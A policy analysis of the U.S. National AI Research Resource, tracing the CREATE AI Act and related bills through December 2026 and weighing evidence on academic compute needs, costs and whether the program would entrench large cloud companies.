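The first was the American Leadership in AI Act, H.R. 8516, which he and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced on April 27, 2026. It combines more than 20 bipartisan proposals, according to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB2385* lists it as related to the CREATE AI Act. The House referred it to seven committees.

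The second, which Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, came out in early June as a discussion draft. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has a full NAIRR section that is much closer to the 2023 bill than to the substitute Obernolte offered later that month. The section keeps the one-year deadline, the Steering Subcommittee under OSTP, cash donations and the "significant percentage" of computing for priority research, but it narrows the priority topics to safety, security and anything else in the public interest. Obernolte put his name to both versions within a month, which suggests that he would give up these clauses to get a law passed.

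The draft also changes which companies qualify. A private firm would need to be under seven years old and have fewer than 500 employees, but would not need federal funding. The ten-person Iowa company's unfunded competitor would qualify if it was young enough. A four-year-old AI startup with 400 staff and billions of dollars from investors would also qualify. An older small firm with a federal grant would no longer qualify automatically, though officials could still designate it as an emerging technology company.

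People fought over the draft's other provisions, not the NAIRR. The draft would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years and require the largest developers to undergo outside audits. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* reported that a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft as a basis for talks. All three of the commission's chairs, Foushee, Lieu and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey, co-sponsor the CREATE AI Act. A larger bill can help a popular measure pass, but its other provisions can also lead the measure's supporters to vote no.

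In July a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, took up the draft's rules for the most advanced models. It proposed audits and transparency reports for those models' developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Those rules came from the draft's first title and the NAIRR was in the fourth, so the new bill probably omitted the NAIRR. Trahan has since revised the bill, but it is still about overseeing frontier models, and a research program would not fit well in it.

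That leaves the annual defense bill. The 2020 law that created the Task Force passed as part of an earlier one. Congress was still working on this year's version in early December 2026, and it is unclear whether negotiators have considered adding the NAIRR.

### Where the bill stood in December 2026

In early September, LegiScan listed no action on H.R. 2385 after the June vote. The committee had ordered the bill reported, but LegiScan showed no filing of the written report that a House bill normally needs to reach the calendar. In the Senate, AIP's *CREATE AI Act of 2026* (2026) recorded only the introduction of S. 4441. In mid-September, no vote on AI regulation was expected soon, according to *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026). This dimmed the prospects of the larger packages as well.

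H.R. 2385, S. 4441 and H.R. 8516 will all lapse on January 3, 2027 unless Congress passes them first. If the bills lapse, supporters would have to reintroduce them and could cite the 29-to-0 vote only as an argument for passing them. NSF's five-year award for the operations center would continue.

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January. This could help the bill, since 26 of its 35 House sponsors are Democrats. Zoe Lofgren, who wrote the $430 million authorization in 2024, was still offering amendments at the June markup. A Democratic majority on her committee could restore the authorization and the language on safety research. The coming majority could also give Democrats a reason to let the current text expire, much as Republicans had little reason to bargain at the end of 2024.

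President Trump would still have to sign the result. His AI Action Plan endorsed a "lean" NAIRR, which fits the June 2026 text better than it fits spending of $430 million a year. The new majority's control of the spending bills may matter more, because appropriators can give NSF money for the NAIRR even if the CREATE AI Act never passes.

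## Does the resource spread access or strengthen the large companies?

The NAIRR has few open opponents in Congress, but researchers and advocacy groups have argued over it since at least 2021. Supporters and critics both think a few companies have too much control over AI research. Supporters expect a shared pool of computing to reduce that control, but critics expect the companies to gain more control because they would supply much of the pool.

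The case in favor has four steps:

- Important AI research needs a lot of compute.
- A few companies hold most of it.
- If the government provided compute, more people could do this research.
- Their work would serve the public, partly because outsiders could test the companies' models.

### How much compute academics have and need

Companies make most notable AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 95 from 2025, of which companies made 87 and universities made one on their own. The list comes from Epoch AI, a research group that picks the models by hand, often because they advanced the state of the art, so the list leaves out most ordinary academic work.

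*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) measures the gap more directly, through a survey of 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four graphics chips for days at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. The sample is small and may overrepresent people with complaints, because the team recruited partly through social media.

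It is less clear whether academics need much more compute. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed more than 500 AI researchers for *Resource Democratization*. Respondents worried more about talent and data than about compute, and academics' answers differed little from those of people in industry.

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave enough detail about their chips, the best-equipped fifth had at least 84 percent of the computing power each year but no more than 32 percent of the citations. Ten times the computing power was associated with a rise of only about 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation rank. *The Role of Computing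 Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found that papers with more computing power drew more citations, but it found no strong link between computing power and whether the authors worked in universities or industry.

These studies cover research that people chose to do, so they miss projects that nobody attempted. The CSET team told AIhub that academics with little compute "have already figured out how to work without it", by choosing topics that need less. Scarcity may therefore partly explain their lack of concern.

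Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of research that can go undone. When OpenAI released CLIP, a model that links images and text, in 2021, researchers credited much of its success to one feature of its training. Only three years later did controlled experiments show that they had given that feature too much credit. Such experiments are expensive because they require training a model several times with one thing changed. The need for compute is concentrated in this kind of work rather than spread across AI research in general.

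### Who would gain

A public resource could narrow the gap between companies and universities without narrowing the gap among universities. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that from 2014 to 2023, the most research-intensive universities, known as R1, accounted for about 71 percent of users and three-quarters of computing time on NSF's shared national systems. Some of this is expected because these universities do much of the country's research. But they also have staff who help with proposals and run complex software, and free computing time does not give a small college such staff.

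Some obstacles come after the award. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a US university whose policy required a review even of free AI tools. A professor there had won 25 seats on a company's AI service and asked for permission to use them. Eighteen days later, the university had issued a ticket number but had not made a decision.

Independent testing of company models is also limited by what developers release. According to Stanford HAI, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, which makes it harder for outsiders to audit them or check safety claims. Developers most often released models through an interface that returns answers without giving access to the model itself. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), an NSF workshop report, points out that this kind of access restricts the research outsiders can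 do.

More chips would not change that. They would help people study open-weight models, which may be the strongest version of the public-interest argument. But the bills now before Congress reserve no computing for safety research, so the amount of testing would depend on NSF's choices.

### The case that it would entrench the companies

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and Data & Society, another research group, made the best-known case against the NAIRR. They submitted *Democratize AI?* to the Task Force in 2021, more than a year before it published its plan. They argued that for years to come only the large technology companies could supply computing at the necessary scale. Public money would therefore go to those companies, and researchers would come to depend on their tools as well as their chips. The companies would keep their market power and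 become harder to regulate.

AI Now Institute and Data & Society had reason to expect this. They quoted John Etchemendy, who had helped start the campaign for a national research cloud, telling *Science* that building something like a supercomputer center would be "a huge mistake" because it would soon be obsolete. The two organizations wanted the money to go instead to scholarships, fellowships in federal agencies, and research on AI's effects in fields such as law and history, which need little compute. Sarah Myers West, one of the authors, was still skeptical after the pilot opened, as she explained in Marketplace's *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

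So far, the pilot has not proved them right about money. Companies mostly gave to the pilot instead of selling to it, and its largest early resources were machines that the government already funded. CSET estimated that six systems at federal laboratories and academic centers had the combined power of about 5,000 H100s, NVIDIA's leading AI chips at the time. But that total makes the public side look stronger than it is, because one supercomputer, Summit, provided 87.5 percent of the power, and its operators expected to shut it down in October 2024. The other five systems came to only about 600 H100s, though NSF has added more since.

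The worry about tools is stronger, and donations make it worse. A student who learns on free Azure credits has a reason to stay with Azure when the credits run out, much as with any free trial. Supporters can point to three safeguards:

- **Public machines.** Slides from the NAIRR Pilot list university and federal systems that include AI chips from Intel, Cerebras, SambaNova and others, so researchers can work without a commercial cloud and, in some cases, without NVIDIA.
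- **Competition.** The Task Force wanted suppliers to compete every two years and capped each award. This could lower prices, but few companies can bid to supply a very large cloud, so the same ones might keep winning.
- **Interoperability.** The House committee's June 2026 amendment would make it easier to move work between systems. It answers the worry about tools most directly, although code tuned for one maker's chips may still need rewriting for another's.

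None of these would do much to reduce market power. NVIDIA's chips provide over 60 percent of the world's AI computing, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. A publicly owned supercomputer usually depends on both companies.

### Pooling government data

AI Now Institute and Data & Society also objected to giving researchers access to government data. Even anonymized records can put privacy at risk, and the groups saw a wide gap between how well privacy protections work in theory and in practice. They wanted the whole project paused until someone could show that the protections worked. They also warned that companies could use models trained on the NAIRR for purposes no reviewer had approved.

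NSF responded to the privacy problem with NAIRR Secure, a part of the pilot for sensitive data led by the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy. Another option is federated learning, in which each hospital keeps its records, trains a shared model on them, and sends out only the resulting changes to the model. Klosowski (2026), in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, urges NSF to test this through its new operations center, but notes that attackers can sometimes recover details of the records from those changes. Klosowski has a stake in the idea as the founder of a company working on it.

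The privacy objection is a good reason to delay opening medical or tax records but a weaker reason to delay the whole NAIRR, since much AI research uses public data. However, the House committee's latest text requires no project reviews, so privacy protection would depend on NSF's own policies.

### What $430 million would rent

The 2024 House committee text would have authorized $430 million a year. In mid-October 2026, customers paid about $2.74 an hour to rent an H100, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that rate, renting one chip around the clock costs about $24,000 a year, so $430 million would rent about 17,900 chips for a year.

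The answer depends heavily on the price. The table adds Amazon's October price for reserved H100s (IntuitionLabs, *H100 Rental Prices Compared*) and a late November price for NVIDIA's newer, faster B200 (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

| Chip and type of price | Price per chip-hour | Chips rented for a year |
|---|---|---|
| H100, actual transactions | $2.74 | about 17,900 |
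| H100, median advertised price | $3.53 | about 13,900 |
| H100, reserved from Amazon | $5.97 | about 8,200 |
| B200, implied market price | $9.52 | about 5,200 |

All four figures assume that every dollar goes to chips and none to staff, data or training.

Meta alone planned to have more than 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024, about 20 times the highest figure in the table. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, so the NAIRR would have about 0.1 percent of it. Rising prices can also reduce what a fixed budget buys. H100 rents were up 40 percent by spring 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

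The same $430 million is a large sum for a university laboratory. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that four H100s could train Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, in eight days. At $2.74 an hour for each H100, that costs about $2,100, so $430 million would pay for roughly 200,000 such runs. The money could instead pay for a few very large runs. Scaled up, CSET's estimates imply that 17,900 H100s running at perfect efficiency could train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in about 18 days, although nobody else could use the NAIRR during that time.

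A NAIRR of this size could not compete with the leading companies, but it could support thousands of careful experiments on smaller models. It would also add little to the companies' revenue, which weakens the criticism that it would entrench them with public money. The companies could still have considerable influence over how researchers are trained, because that influence depends more on how many people use their tools than on how much money is spent.

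All this depends on a budget that Congress has never approved. The $30 million that Senator Heinrich once put into a spending bill would rent about 1,250 H100s. Brookings similarly wrote that the pilot, at its funding level, could expand only by using existing chips.

### Owning the machines instead

Supporters of a "public option" for AI want the government to own and run the computing, as some cities run their own electric utilities. The NAIRR already uses public supercomputers, but it also relies on commercial clouds and mainly serves researchers. A full public option could also sell computing to businesses and so compete with the cloud companies. The NAIRR cannot put the same pressure on their prices because most of their customers are not allowed to use it.

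Buying also looks cheaper than renting for machines in constant use. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a server with eight A100s, the chip before the H100, cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. At their 2024 price of about $30,000 per H100, $430 million would buy about 14,300 chips. The same money would rent more chips for a year at the lowest price in the table, but the government would still have the purchased chips the following year. The purchase price leaves out buildings, electricity and staff, so the real saving would be smaller.

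Etchemendy's warning about obsolescence applies here, but obsolescence matters less for research than for building the most advanced models. Many academics in the 2024 survey were still using chips several years old. One respondent described a Swiss national initiative that would give the country's universities about 10,000 H100s, roughly twice CSET's estimate for the American pilot at its start.

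Steady funding is the harder problem. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, warned in 2023 that funding the NAIRR from several agencies' budgets could leave researchers facing shortfalls, and that its many committees could slow purchases. Later versions of the bill removed most of the committees but did not make the funding more certain. An agency can cancel a rental contract if its budget is cut, but it has to keep paying to power and maintain a data center it owns.

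### What the companies' support shows

The House Science Committee lists OpenAI, Google and IBM as endorsers of the 2023 bill, without giving their reasons. Their support suggests they did not see the bill as a threat. It put no new duties on them, it could bring business to those that sell cloud computing, and it would train people they might want to hire.

That fits both the critics' theory and the view that the NAIRR would benefit almost everyone. The same list includes the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted strict rules for advanced AI. Engine told the committee that shared compute and data would lower barriers for startups. The companies' private requests would be better evidence. If they had pressed NSF to buy cloud credits instead of public machines, for example, the critics would have a much stronger case.

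### The evidence that would settle it

The pilot has run for almost three years, long enough to test several of these claims. A breakdown of computing time by supplier would be the most useful figure, because it would show how much researchers depend on company clouds. NSF has published a list of projects with their allocated hours. CSET used that list for its 2024 estimate, but the estimate covered only the public systems.

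A breakdown by type of institution would show whether the pilot spread access more widely than the older national systems, where R1 universities used three-quarters of the computing time. NSF's public updates mention projects in all 50 states, and *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes "tremendous demand", including from underserved institutions. But a state would count toward the 50 even if its only project were at its largest university.

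Showing whether users become dependent on the companies would require following them after their free credits expire, to see whether they move to a public machine, pay the same company or drop the project. NSF does not appear to have published such data, or a count of the pilot projects that independently tested company models. Lavinda reviewed ten programs that give academics access to AI, including the NAIRR pilot, and found that seven reported no measure of use or results. The new operations center has to collect users' feedback, so it could gather these figures without waiting for Congress.
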